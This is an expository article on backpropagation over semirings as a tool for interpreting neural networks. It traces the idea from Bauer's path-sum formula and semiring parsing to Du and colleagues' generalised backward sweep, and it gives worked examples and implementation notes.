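# Backpropagation over semirings as a tool for analysing neural networks

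## The gradient as a sum over paths

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing how a neural network's output responds to small changes in its inputs and internal values. Each training step needs the derivative of an error measure with respect to every adjustable number in the network, and backpropagation finds all of these derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input. The sweep combines numbers only by addition and multiplication. Backpropagation over semirings replaces these with another pair of operations that obeys the same algebraic laws, so the sweep computes something other than a derivative, such as the number of routes by which an input can affect the output. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* as a way to study what happens inside a trained network.

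### Computation graphs, local derivatives and gradients

A neural network is a composition of simple operations such as sums, products and exponentials. In its computation graph, each node is one of these operations, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second directly uses the first one's result. The graph has no cycles, even for a network that loops over a text word by word, provided that each pass through the loop gets its own nodes.

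Every edge has a local derivative, which is the derivative of the node at its head with respect to the node at its tail. If $b = 3a$, a small increase in $a$ produces three times that increase in $b$, so the local derivative is 3. Linnainmaa (1976) tabulated local derivatives for basic arithmetic in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*. A sum has local derivative 1 with respect to each of its terms, and a difference $u - v$ has 1 with respect to $u$ and −1 with respect to $v$. A product $u \times v$ has local derivative $v$ with respect to $u$ and $u$ with respect to $v$, both evaluated at their current values.

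Because of that last rule, the numbers on the edges depend on the network's input. The gradient graph is the computation graph for one particular input, with each edge labelled by its local derivative. A different sentence or image gives a different gradient graph, even though the network is the same.

The gradient describes the effect over the whole distance, from a chosen node through everything in between to the output. Strictly speaking it is the list of derivatives with respect to all the inputs, but people also use the word for a single entry in the list. It supplies the best straight-line approximation to the function near the current input:

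$$f(\mathbf{x} + \epsilon \mathbf{v}) \approx f(\mathbf{x}) + \epsilon\, \nabla f(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

for a small step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction $\mathbf{v}$. This is why gradients are useful for interpretation as well as for training. If the entry for one pixel is close to zero, a small change to that pixel should barely move the network's prediction. If the entry is large, whether positive or negative, the prediction is sensitive to the pixel. A saliency map is a picture of these sensitivities across an image. The same derivative exists for internal nodes, so researchers also use it to rank the neurons inside a network.

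How far to trust such rankings is disputed. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness of gradient-based explanations has been contentious for years, though researchers still use them. One common complaint is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. For example, the gradient of $y = \max(0, x - 1)$ at $x = 0.5$ is 0, yet raising $x$ to 3 would raise $y$ to 2. Anything computed from the gradient graph has the same limit.

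### Bauer's formula

Consider a graph with one input $x$, one output $y$ and four nodes in between. The input feeds $a$ and $b$, each of which feeds both $c$ and $d$, and these two feed $y$. The local derivatives are:

- $x \to a = 1$ and $x \to b = -1$
- $a \to c = 3$ and $a \to d = -1$
- $b \to c = 1$ and $b \to d = 4$
- $c \to y = 1$ and $d \to y = -1$

For example, the operations $a = x$, $b = -x$, $c = 3a + b$, $d = -a + 4b$ and $y = c - d$ have these local derivatives, if a weighted sum counts as one operation. Four paths lead from $x$ to $y$. The weight of a path is the product of the local derivatives along it.

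| Path | Product | Path weight |
|---|---|---|
| via $a$, $c$ | 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 |
| via $a$, $d$ | 1 × (−1) × (−1) | 1 |
| via $b$, $c$ | (−1) × 1 × 1 | −1 |
| via $b$, $d$ | (−1) × 4 × (−1) | 4 |

The four weights add up to 7. Substituting the operations into one another gives $c = 2x$, $d = -5x$ and therefore $y = 7x$, so the gradient is indeed 7.

This holds for every computation graph. Du and colleagues credit the general statement to a 1974 paper on rounding error by Friedrich Bauer, and Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives its usual name, Bauer's formula. With $v_N$ for the output, $v_i$ for the chosen node and $\mathcal{P}(i,N)$ for the set of all paths from one to the other,

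$$\frac{dv_N}{dv_i} = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(i,N)} \; \prod_{(j,k) \in p} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j}$$

where each factor on the right is the local derivative on one edge of the path $p$. The paths may share edges. Griewank describes them as "edge disjoint", which is too strict: in Griewank's own small example, both paths from the first input begin with the same edge.

The proof applies the chain rule repeatedly. The derivative of the output with respect to $x$ is a sum over the nodes that feed directly into the output. Each term is the local derivative of the output with respect to one of these nodes, multiplied by the derivative of that node with respect to $x$. The chain rule expands this second factor in the same way, and so on back to $x$. Each term is then the product of the local derivatives along one path from $x$ to the output, and every path is included. *Total stochastic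 gradient algorithms and applications in reinforcement learning* (2019) derives the formula this way.

The running example is linear, so its edge labels are the same for every $x$. Reps (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation and Backpropagation*, works through an example with products, $h(u, v) = (u + 4v) \times ((u + v) \times v)$ at $u = 3$ and $v = 5$. Two paths lead from $u$ to the output. The path through $u + 4v$ has weight 1 × 40, since the other factor in the final product equals 40. The path through $u + v$ has weight 1 × 5 × 23. The derivative with respect to $u$ is therefore 40 + 115 = 155, which matches ordinary calculus. If $u$ changes from 3 to 4, the labels 40 and 23 become 45 and 24, and the derivative becomes 165.

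### Too many paths to list

Four paths are easy to write down. But suppose the middle of the graph had thirty layers instead of two layers, each with two nodes that feed both nodes of the next layer. Each extra layer doubles the number of paths and adds only four edges, so the graph would have 120 edges and $2^{30}$ paths, a little over a billion. With wider layers, the number of paths grows even faster. Three fully connected layers of 1,000 nodes each have $1{,}000^3$ paths, or a billion, between one input and one output, on about two million edges. A fourth layer of the same width brings the number of paths to a trillion and adds another million edges.

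Du and colleagues describe an earlier method that ranked paths by listing all of them. This was feasible for the 40,000 paths in a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language network. But for BERT, a larger language model, the follow-up work had to use an approximation that might miss the right paths.

Sampling some of the paths at random avoids summing over all of them. Oktay, McGreivy and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* to save memory during training. Sampling gives the right gradient on average, and it works well when a graph consists of a few independent paths. But when the layers interleave, as they do in most networks, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with depth. In their first attempts on neural networks, the variance grew so much that training did not converge, and they had to design sampling schemes for particular architectures.

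### Backpropagation on the example

What makes the exact sum affordable is the distributive law. Both paths through $a$ start with the edge $x \to a$, so that factor can come out in front:

$$1 \times 3 \times 1 \;+\; 1 \times (-1) \times (-1) \;=\; 1 \times \big(3 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1)\big) = 1 \times 4$$

The bracket is the derivative of $y$ with respect to $a$. It depends only on what lies between $a$ and the output, so one calculation of it serves every path that arrives at $a$, however many there are. Backpropagation makes the same saving at every node, starting from the output:

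1. At $y$, the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1.
2. At $c$, one edge leads onward: 1 × 1 = 1.
3. At $d$, one edge leads onward: (−1) × 1 = −1.
4. At $a$, two edges lead onward, to $c$ and $d$: 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 4.
5. At $b$, likewise: 1 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = −3.
6. At $x$, the edges lead to $a$ and $b$: 1 × 4 + (−1) × (−3) = 7.

At each node, the sweep multiplies the local derivative on every outgoing edge by the value already computed at the edge's far end, then adds the products. Each edge requires one multiplication and at most one addition, so the time grows in proportion to the number of edges. This saves little work on a graph this small, but with the thirty layers above, the sweep handles 120 edges instead of a billion paths.

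Linnainmaa published this procedure in English in 1976 to trace how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, without reference to neural networks. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa had the idea in a Copenhagen park in 1970, and several people in other fields discovered it independently. According to *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), machine learning researchers worked out derivatives by hand until the early 2010s, when they gradually switched almost entirely to software.

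A sweep in the other direction, from input to output, gives the same 7. The *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) review sets out that version, which computes derivatives alongside the program itself. The two directions differ in what else they deliver. A forward sweep finds the derivatives of every node with respect to one input, whereas a backward sweep finds the derivatives of one output with respect to every node. Networks in training have one output, the error, and a great many parameters, so backward is far cheaper. Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2023), in *BACKpropagation through BACK substitution with a BACKslash*, count the multiplications for a chain of $n$ steps with a parameter entering at each one: $n(n-1)/2$ going forward and $2n - 3$ going backward. For a hundred steps, that is 4,950 against 197. (They use "path weight" for the total over all paths between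 two nodes, where the usage above is the product along a single path.)

The Baur–Strassen theorem, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) ranks among the pillars of modern machine learning, states that computing the gradient of a function with one output takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the multiple as two to four in practice. Linnainmaa's test, on a polynomial of degree one thousand, took about twenty times as long with the derivatives as without, mostly because of bookkeeping. The backward sweep also needs memory because it uses the intermediate values of the forward calculation in reverse order, so the program must store or recompute them.

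### The laws the sweep relies on

The six steps depend only on a few laws that addition and multiplication satisfy. A semiring is any set with two operations that satisfy those laws. We write $\oplus$ for the operation that acts as addition, $\otimes$ for the one that acts as multiplication, and $\bar{0}$ and $\bar{1}$ for the elements that act as zero and one.

| Law | Why the sweep needs it |
|---|---|
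| $p \oplus q = q \oplus p$ and $(p \oplus q) \oplus r = p \oplus (q \oplus r)$ | Paths have no natural order, so the total must not depend on the order or grouping in which they come in. |
| $\bar{0} \oplus p = p$ | Each node needs a neutral starting total before any path has contributed. |
| $(p \otimes q) \otimes r = p \otimes (q \otimes r)$ | The sweep multiplies a path together from the output end, and this must agree with multiplying from the input end. |
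| $\bar{1} \otimes p = p \otimes \bar{1} = p$ | The output needs a starting value that leaves the last edge of each path unchanged. |
| $p \otimes (q \oplus r) = (p \otimes q) \oplus (p \otimes r)$, and the same with $p$ on the right | A factor that several paths share can be applied once, to their total. |
| $\bar{0} \otimes p = p \otimes \bar{0} = \bar{0}$ | An edge of weight zero must cancel every path that runs through it. |

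Ordinary backpropagation uses the sum-product semiring, which is the real numbers with $+$, $\times$, 0 and 1. A semiring does not need subtraction, because the sweep only adds and multiplies. The −1 on an edge of the example is an element of the set. The operation $\otimes$ does not have to be commutative, because the edges of a path keep their order. Square matrices of a fixed size therefore form a semiring, even though $AB$ and $BA$ usually differ.

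The laws exclude some natural candidates, such as replacing addition with the mean of two values to find the average path weight. This operation is not associative. For the weights 3, 1 and −1, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.5, whereas averaging the last two and then averaging the result with the first gives 1.5. The answer would therefore depend on how the paths were grouped in the graph.

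### What the sum leaves out

Backpropagation is fast because it adds up the paths, but the resulting total doesn't show whether a few paths dominate the gradient. Du and colleagues start from this shortcoming. The values at the intermediate nodes don't always show this either. In the example, the path with the largest weight, 4, goes through $b$. But $a$ looks like the more important route, because the paths through $a$ contribute 4 in total, while those through $b$ contribute only 3 once the other path's weight of −1 is included.

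A gradient of 7 could come from one path of weight 7, from 7,000 paths of weight 0.001 each, or from 1,000 paths of weight 1 and 993 of weight −1 that nearly cancel. These are very different computations, and we can't tell from the gradient alone which one took place.

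## Semiring parsing, where the method comes from

Computational linguists had already faced this problem with sentences. An ambiguous sentence can have a huge number of grammatical analyses. A linguist may want to know how many there are, which one is most probable, or the total probability of the sentence over all of them. Like backpropagation, parsing algorithms use the distributive law to compute these answers without listing the analyses. Goodman (1999) showed in *Semiring Parsing* that one description of a parser yields all of these answers if we change only the semiring.

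### Grammars, derivations and charts

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for replacing a symbol with other symbols or with words. In a probabilistic grammar each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol add up to 1. In the small grammar below, S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase, PP for a prepositional phrase, V for a verb and P for a preposition:

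- S → NP VP (probability 1)
- VP → V NP (0.5) and VP → VP PP (0.5)
- NP → NP PP (0.2), NP → *Ann* (0.4), NP → *men* (0.2) and NP → *telescopes* (0.2)
- PP → P NP (1), V → *saw* (1) and P → *with* (1)

A derivation starts from S and applies rules until only words remain. The sentence "Ann saw men with telescopes" has two derivations. In the first, "with telescopes" attaches to "saw men", so Ann is looking through the telescopes. In the second, it attaches to "men", so the men have the telescopes. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its rules. This product is 0.004 for the first derivation and 0.0016 for the second.

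Longer sentences can have too many derivations to list. Goodman's example is a grammar that builds strings of the letter x by joining pairs of shorter strings. A string of three x's has two derivations, and a string of twenty has 1,767,263,190.

A parser handles this by filling in a chart, a table with one entry, called an item, for each symbol and each stretch of words that the symbol can produce. It starts with single words and builds the items for longer stretches from those for shorter ones. Both readings of the example use the item "with telescopes" as a PP, but the parser computes it only once. For the string of twenty x's, each rule that joins two symbols applies in just 1,330 places.

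### One parser and seven semirings

The standard chart parser is the CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. In its simplest form it only recognises sentences, so each item is either true or false. It uses "and" to combine a rule with the shorter items the rule needs, and "or" to combine the different ways of building the same item. Goodman compares this version with the one that computes probabilities. The two programs are almost identical, except that the second replaces "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication, and the value "true" for each rule with the rule's probability.

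The general version works with any semiring. If $R(r)$ is the value of rule $r$, then

$$V(\text{sentence}) = \bigoplus_{\text{derivations } D} \; \bigotimes_{r \in D} R(r)$$

This has the same form as Bauer's formula, with derivations in place of paths and rules in place of edges. Goodman lists seven semirings, which give the following results for the example.

| Semiring | $\oplus$ | $\otimes$ | Value of a rule | Result for "Ann saw men with telescopes" |
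|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | or | and | true | true: the grammar can produce it |
| Counting | + | × | 1 | 2 derivations |
| Inside | + | × | its probability | 0.0056, the probability of the sentence |
| Viterbi | max | × | its probability | 0.004, the probability of the best derivation |
| Derivation forest | union of sets | joining lists of rules | a set containing only that rule | both derivations |
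| Viterbi-derivation | keep the more probable | multiply probabilities and join lists | its probability and its name | 0.004 and the derivation where Ann has the telescopes |
| Viterbi-n-best | keep the $n$ most probable | combine every pair, keep the $n$ most probable | its probability and its name | for $n = 2$, both derivations in order of probability |

The inside semiring is the sum-product semiring on non-negative numbers, and the Viterbi semiring is the max-product semiring on numbers from 0 to 1. The chart for the example shows where the semirings part ways:

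| Words | Symbol | Counting | Inside | Viterbi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with telescopes | PP | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| saw men | VP | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| men with telescopes | NP | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| saw men with telescopes | VP | 2 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| Ann saw men with telescopes | S | 2 | 0.0056 | 0.004 |

Only the long verb phrase can arise in two ways. Joining "saw" to "men with telescopes" gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.008 = 0.004. Joining "saw men" to "with telescopes" gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. The inside semiring adds these numbers and the Viterbi semiring keeps the larger. In the counting semiring, each way has the value 1, and adding them gives 2. The last step multiplies by the value for "Ann", which is 0.4 in the two probability semirings and 1 in the counting semiring.

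A parser that returns the best derivation as well as its probability must handle ties carefully. In Goodman's string of three x's, both derivations have probability 0.1024. Practical parsers pick one arbitrarily, but Goodman points out that this breaks the associative law, so the Viterbi-derivation semiring keeps both. Gildea notes in *Efficient Outside Computation* (2020) that breaking ties in a fixed order also works.

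A parser that recognises sentences may give wrong results when its operations are replaced with those of another semiring. Goodman proves that the result is correct for every semiring if each derivation in the grammar corresponds to exactly one derivation in the parser, with the same rules in the same order. A parser that finds the same analysis twice still recognises the sentence correctly, because "true or true" is true, and still finds the right maximum, but its count and its total probability are too high.

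If a grammar contains a loop, such as the rules A → B and B → A, a sentence can have infinitely many derivations, and the method for summing their values depends on the semiring. Computation graphs have no cycles, so this problem doesn't arise for neural networks.

Goodman traces the link between grammars and semirings to Chomsky and Schützenberger in 1963, and credits Teitelbaum with showing in 1973 that the CKY algorithm works with any semiring. Teitelbaum hoped the algebra would spare people from rediscovering the same techniques piecemeal, but Goodman complained in 1999 that they were still doing so.

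### Inside and outside values

The inside column of the chart gives each item's inside value, which is the total probability of all the ways to derive the item's words from its symbol. The outside value covers the rest of the sentence. It is the total probability of all the ways to complete a derivation around the item, where the probability of each way is the product of the probabilities of the rules used outside the item. The inside value times the outside value is the total probability of all derivations that use the item.

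For "saw men" as a verb phrase, the inside value is 0.1. The outside value is the product of 0.4 for "Ann", 0.5 for the rule VP → VP PP and 0.2 for "with telescopes", which is 0.04. Multiplying the inside and outside values gives 0.004, and dividing that by the probability of the sentence, 0.0056, gives about 0.71. This is the probability, under the grammar, of the reading where Ann has the telescopes. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes the same use of outside values to find how probable each symbol is over any stretch of words.

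Outside values are harder to program than inside values. Goodman remarks that their formulas are about twice as complicated, and that swapping the semiring in an inside algorithm doesn't produce outside values. *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop* (Eisner, 2016) showed that the formulas don't need to be derived by hand. The inside algorithm consists entirely of additions and multiplications, so it has a computation graph, with the rule probabilities as inputs and the probability of the sentence as output. Ordinary backpropagation through this graph gives a derivative for every item, which is the item's outside value.

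The probability of the sentence equals the item's inside value times its outside value, plus the probabilities of the derivations that don't use the item. So if the inside value rises by a small amount, the sentence's probability rises by that amount times the outside value.

We can check this on "with telescopes", using the local derivatives of the inside algorithm:

- from "with telescopes" to the long verb phrase: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, where 0.1 is the inside value of "saw men"
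- from "with telescopes" to "men with telescopes": 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- from "men with telescopes" to the long verb phrase: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- from the long verb phrase to the sentence: 1 × 0.4 = 0.4

Two paths lead from "with telescopes" to the sentence. Their weights are 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.008, which add up to an outside value of 0.028. Multiplying by the inside value of 0.2 gives 0.0056, which is the probability of the whole sentence because both readings use this phrase.

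Eisner then finds how often each rule occurs in a derivation on average, given the sentence. This average is the derivative of the log of the sentence's probability with respect to the log of the rule's probability. For NP → NP PP it is 0.0016 / 0.0056, or about 0.29. Linguists use these averages to train grammars from text. They had computed them since the 1970s, and Eisner says they were using backpropagation without realising it.

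The result also helps catch inefficient algorithms. Because backpropagation takes so little compute, an outside pass should never be much slower than the inside pass. Eisner mentions a published method whose inside pass took time proportional to $n^3$ for a sentence of $n$ words, while the inside and outside passes together took time proportional to $n^5$.

### Trees and paths

Parsing is in one respect harder than analysing a gradient graph, because a single rule can combine several items. The rule VP → VP PP, for example, combines two items, such as "saw men" and "with telescopes", and multiplies their values. A derivation is therefore a tree, and the parse forest, which connects all the items in a chart through the rules that build them, needs edges with several starting points.

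In a gradient graph, every edge has one starting point. Two edges that enter the same node belong to different paths, and their contributions add. This holds even where the network multiplies two numbers, because the forward calculation has already fixed the labels on both edges.

Outside values in a parse forest allow a similar simplification. Gildea writes them as a sum over paths from an item to the complete sentence. At each rule along a path, the inside values of the other items are already known, so the rule has only one unknown. The inside value of "saw men" became part of an edge label in this way in the example above.

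Commutativity matters because an item in a tree can have others on both its left and its right. Suppose a rule combines three items as $a \otimes x \otimes b$, and we want the outside value of $x$. If $\otimes$ is commutative, we can store $a \otimes b$ and multiply by $x$ later. If it isn't, as when $\otimes$ joins lists of rules, we must store the left and right factors as a pair, separately for each path. Goodman's general solution stores sets of these pairs, but Gildea points out that the sets can grow exponentially.

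Gildea found efficient methods for some semirings that aren't commutative. If $\oplus$ always returns one of its two arguments, as when the parser keeps only the best derivation, one pair per item is enough. For $d \times d$ matrices, $d^4$ numbers per item are enough, however large the forest is. Gildea left open whether an efficient method exists for every semiring.

Paths avoid the problem because everything else on a path comes either before or after a given node. The total over all paths through a node is therefore the total up to the node multiplied by the total from the node onward, in that order, whether or not $\otimes$ is commutative.

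The hidden Markov model, a language model that assigns a tag such as "noun" or "verb" to each word in turn, already has this simpler structure. Eisner describes it as a grammar in which every tree has the same shape, so the possible analyses are paths through an ordinary graph without cycles. The inside and outside passes then become the backward and forward algorithms, which researchers had developed separately for these models.

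*Semiring Frameworks and Algorithms for Shortest-Distance Problems* (Mohri, 2002) is the standard account for general graphs. The weight of a path is the $\otimes$-product of its edges, and the "shortest distance" between two nodes is the $\oplus$-sum over all paths between them. Adding weights along each path and taking the minimum over paths gives the ordinary shortest distance. With other semirings the name can mislead, because there may be no path whose weight equals the distance. In the four-path example of the previous section, the sum-product distance is the gradient, 7, but no path has that weight.

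Mohri allows any semiring if the graph has no cycles, but requires extra conditions on the semiring if it does. Du and colleagues present backpropagation as a case of Mohri's problem and compare their change of semiring to the step from the inside algorithm to the version of CKY that finds the best parse.

### More semirings, and logical formulas

Many other semirings are available. Vieira (2023), in *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gives a catalogue that includes these:

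| Semiring | $\oplus$ | $\otimes$ | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-plus (tropical) | min | + | the cheapest path |
| Max-plus | max | + | the longest path |
| Maximum-capacity | max | min | the path whose narrowest edge is widest |
| Formal languages | union | joining strings | all the sequences of labels that occur along paths |
| Expectation | addition of pairs | a product rule for pairs | averages over paths, including entropy |

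The catalogue also covers semirings for databases, where the result shows which combinations of records led to an answer. Vieira explains that semirings are appealing because they separate the task of encoding all the derivations compactly from the task of deciding how to evaluate and combine them. Dyna, a programming language built around this idea, can specify the inside algorithm in a few rules. *Automating the Analysis of Parsing Algorithms (and other Dynamic Programs)* (2025) explains that the value of any item in such a program is the sum over all its proofs, where each proof contributes the product of the values it starts from.

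The same idea applies to logic. Maene and De Raedt (2025), in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, work with formulas whose variables are true or false. A model of a formula is an assignment that makes it true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. If each literal $\ell$ has a label $\alpha(\ell)$ in the semiring, the algebraic model count of a formula $\varphi$ is

$$\mathrm{AMC}(\varphi) = \bigoplus_{\text{models } I \text{ of } \varphi} \; \bigotimes_{\ell \in I} \alpha(\ell)$$

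Their example is "($x$ or $y$) and $z$", which has three models. Setting every label to 1 and using ordinary arithmetic gives 3. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are independently true with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the models have probabilities 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36. The sum-product semiring gives 0.44, the probability that the formula is true, and the max-product semiring gives 0.36, the probability of the most likely model.

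As with Goodman's parsers, double counting is a danger. If we replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication in the formula, we get (0.5 + 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.48, because the model in which $x$ and $y$ are both true counts twice. Rewriting the formula as "($x$ or (not $x$ and $y$)) and $z$" makes the alternatives exclusive and gives the correct value, 0.44.

Maene and De Raedt also define a gradient for any commutative semiring. Its entry for a literal is the model count after fixing that literal as true and leaving out its label. For $z$ in the sum-product semiring, this is the ordinary derivative, 0.55. In the Boolean semiring, where calculus has no derivative, the entry is true exactly when the formula can be true with $z$ true. One backward sweep computes all the entries. The forward and backward calculations both use the chosen semiring, as in Goodman's parsers. Du and colleagues,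 by contrast, run the neural network forward in ordinary arithmetic and change the operations only in the backward sweep.

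## Backpropagation over a semiring

In Du and colleagues' method, the choice of semiring affects only how the backward pass combines the network's local derivatives, not the derivatives themselves or the network's prediction.

### The algorithm

Number the nodes $v_1, \dots, v_N$ so that each comes after the nodes that feed it, with the output last. Once an ordinary forward pass has fixed the local derivatives, the backward sweep fills a table $B$ with one semiring value per node:

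```
1  for every node v:  B[v] ← 0̄
2  B[v_N] ← 1̄
3  for i = N, N−1, ..., 1:
4      for every node u that feeds v_i:
5          B[u] ← B[u] ⊕ ( λ(∂v_i/∂u) ⊗ B[v_i] )
6  return B
```

Line 1 sets each node's total to the neutral value for $\oplus$, which depends on the semiring. With maximum as $\oplus$ and addition as $\otimes$, it is $-\infty$, and starting from 0 would give wrong results whenever all the true values were negative. Line 2 sets the output's total to the neutral value for $\otimes$. Lines 3 and 4 visit every edge once, starting from the output. Line 5 uses $\otimes$ to combine the edge's label with the total at the node the edge leads to, then uses $\oplus$ to combine the result with the total at the node the edge comes from.

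The function $\lambda$ in line 5 is the lift, which turns a local derivative into an element of the semiring. Du and colleagues leave it out of their printed algorithm and describe it separately for entropy, but most of the useful semirings need a lift.

| Semiring | Lift of a local derivative $w$ | $\oplus$ | $\otimes$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product | $w$ | + | × |
| Counting | 1 | + | × |
| Max-product | $\lvert w \rvert$ | max | × |
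| Tropical | $\log \lvert w \rvert$ | max | + |
| Expectation | the pair $\lvert w \rvert$, $-\lvert w \rvert \log \lvert w \rvert$ | addition of pairs | product rule for pairs |

The absolute value is needed because max-product is not a semiring when negative numbers are included. With any of these lifts, multiplying two derivatives and then lifting gives the same result as lifting them and then applying $\otimes$, so the product along a path depends only on the path's weight. Other lifts don't have this property. For example, if every edge gets the value 1 in the tropical semiring, the sweep returns the number of edges on the longest path, whatever the derivatives are.

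On the four-path example from the first section, the sweep produces these values:

| Node | Sum-product | Counting | Max-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $d$ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| $b$ | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| $x$ | 7 | 4 | 4 |

At $a$, the max-product sweep compares 3 × 1 with 1 × 1 and keeps 3. At $x$, it compares the 3 from $a$ with the 4 from $b$ and keeps 4. In the last row, the number of paths and the weight of the strongest path are coincidentally both 4.

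### Why the result is a sum over paths

Write $w(p)$ for the $\otimes$-product of the lifted derivatives along a path $p$, and $\lambda_{ik}$ for the lifted derivative on the edge from $v_i$ to $v_k$. The claim is that when the loop reaches $v_i$,

$$B[v_i] = \bigoplus_{p \in \mathcal{P}(i,N)} w(p)$$

The proof is by induction, backward from the output. The only path from $v_N$ to itself has no edges, and a product with no factors is $\bar{1}$, which is the value set in line 2.

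Now take an earlier node $v_i$ and assume the claim for every later node. All edges out of $v_i$ lead to later nodes, so the loop has already processed each of them once, using the final value at its far end. Therefore

$$B[v_i] = \bigoplus_{i \to k} \lambda_{ik} \otimes B[v_k] = \bigoplus_{i \to k} \lambda_{ik} \otimes \Big( \bigoplus_{q \in \mathcal{P}(k,N)} w(q) \Big) = \bigoplus_{i \to k} \; \bigoplus_{q \in \mathcal{P}(k,N)} \lambda_{ik} \otimes w(q)$$

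The last equality follows from the distributive law, which the proof uses nowhere else. Every path from $v_i$ to the output consists of a first edge and a remaining path $q$, so the double sum on the right includes each path exactly once. If $v_k$ has no path to the output, its value is still $\bar{0}$, and $\lambda_{ik} \otimes \bar{0}$ adds nothing to the sum.

The proof works for arbitrary labels, not just those that come from derivatives. It therefore shows that the arithmetic is correct, but not whether the measured paths matter to the network's behaviour.

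### One value for a whole token

A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the version of BERT that Du and colleagues studied, the list has 512 entries. A token therefore corresponds to 512 nodes, and the sweep returns 512 separate values for it. To get a single value, they define the aggregated derivative with respect to a set of nodes $\mathcal{V}$ as

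$$\bigoplus_{v \in \mathcal{V}} B[v]$$

We get the same value by adding a source node $v_0$ to the gradient graph, with an edge labelled $\bar{1}$ to every node in $\mathcal{V}$. Line 5 then gives $v_0$ the sum of the terms $\bar{1} \otimes B[v]$, which is the aggregated derivative. The aggregate is therefore also a sum over paths, so the proof above covers it. For example, the entropy of a token measures the spread over all paths from all 512 coordinates together, which in general differs from the average of 512 separate entropies.

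In the sum-product semiring, the aggregate is the effect of raising every coordinate by the same small amount, which researchers seldom want to know. Suppose $a$ and $b$ in the example were the two coordinates of a token. Their derivatives are 4 and −3, so the aggregate is 1, although the output is sensitive to both. Nothing cancels in the counting semiring, which gives 4 paths, or in the max-product semiring, which gives a strongest path of weight 4.

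### Paths through one node or edge

As with inside and outside values, measuring all the paths through a node $v$ takes two totals. $B[v]$ is the total from $v$ onward. A second sweep, from a chosen source toward the output, supplies the total up to $v$. It starts with $\bar{1}$ at the source and $\bar{0}$ at the other nodes that nothing feeds:

$$F[v_k] = \bigoplus_{j \to k} F[v_j] \otimes \lambda_{jk}$$

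This sweep uses the chosen semiring, so it is separate from the network's own forward pass. The two tables then give

$$\text{all paths through } v_k: \; F[v_k] \otimes B[v_k] \qquad\quad \text{all paths through } j \to k: \; F[v_j] \otimes \lambda_{jk} \otimes B[v_k]$$

Distributivity justifies both formulas, since multiplying out the totals pairs every way of arriving with every way of continuing.

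In the example, max-product gives $F[c] = 3$ and $F[d] = 4$. Both nodes have $B = 1$, so these values are also the weights of the strongest paths through $c$ and $d$. The strongest path through the edge $b \to c$ has weight 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. In the sum-product semiring, the paths through $c$ contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and those through $d$ contribute (−5) × (−1) = 5. Every path passes through exactly one of these nodes, so the contributions add up to the gradient of 7.

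Paths that avoid a node are harder to aggregate when the semiring has no subtraction. In ordinary arithmetic, the paths that avoid $d$ contribute 7 − 5 = 2. Maximum has no inverse, so if the strongest path overall and the strongest path through $d$ both have weight 4, these two numbers don't determine the strongest path that avoids $d$. Finding it takes another sweep with the edges into $d$ set to $\bar{0}$, or a comparison with the other nodes in the same layer.

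### Additions hidden inside the software

Line 5 can't simply be changed in the popular frameworks, because they don't contain such a line. They work with tensors, which are whole arrays of numbers, and each operation has a built-in backward formula. The formula multiplies the derivatives that arrive from later operations by the local derivatives, often without listing the local derivatives separately.

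In 2024 a student at ETH Zürich asked how to add semirings to PyTorch. In the resulting forum discussion, *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation*, a PyTorch developer replied that the addition is fairly simple to replace where PyTorch merges gradients from different operations. The multiplication is harder to replace because it is part of every backward formula, and rewriting all the formulas would be a lot of work.

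Another participant pointed out that many of the additions also happen inside the backward formulas. For example, when a network adds a row of two numbers to each row of a three-by-two table, which is called broadcasting, it uses each of the two numbers three times. The backward formula adds up the three contributions for each number, so the framework's merging step receives only their total. A max-product version of the formula would have to take their maximum instead.

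Matrix multiplication has the same problem on a much larger scale. In the example, the step from $a$ and $b$ to $c$ and $d$ is a multiplication by a two-by-two matrix. Suppose we take absolute values of all the labels and replace addition with maximum only in the merging step. The matrix formula still adds, giving 3 + 1 = 4 at $a$ and 1 + 4 = 5 at $b$. The merging step at $x$ then takes the maximum, and the program returns 5 without an error. This number is meaningless, because it is neither the weight of the strongest path, 4, nor the total absolute weight, 9.

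### The authors' library and a tensor subclass

Du and colleagues avoided the problem by writing their own library, brunoflow. They started by translating Daniel Ritchie's small teaching library of the same name into JAX, a Python system for numerical computing. The user builds a function from node objects and calls the backward sweep once. For $x^2$ at $x = 10$, the node for $x$ then holds the gradient, 20, and can return the entropy, which is 0 because there is only one path.

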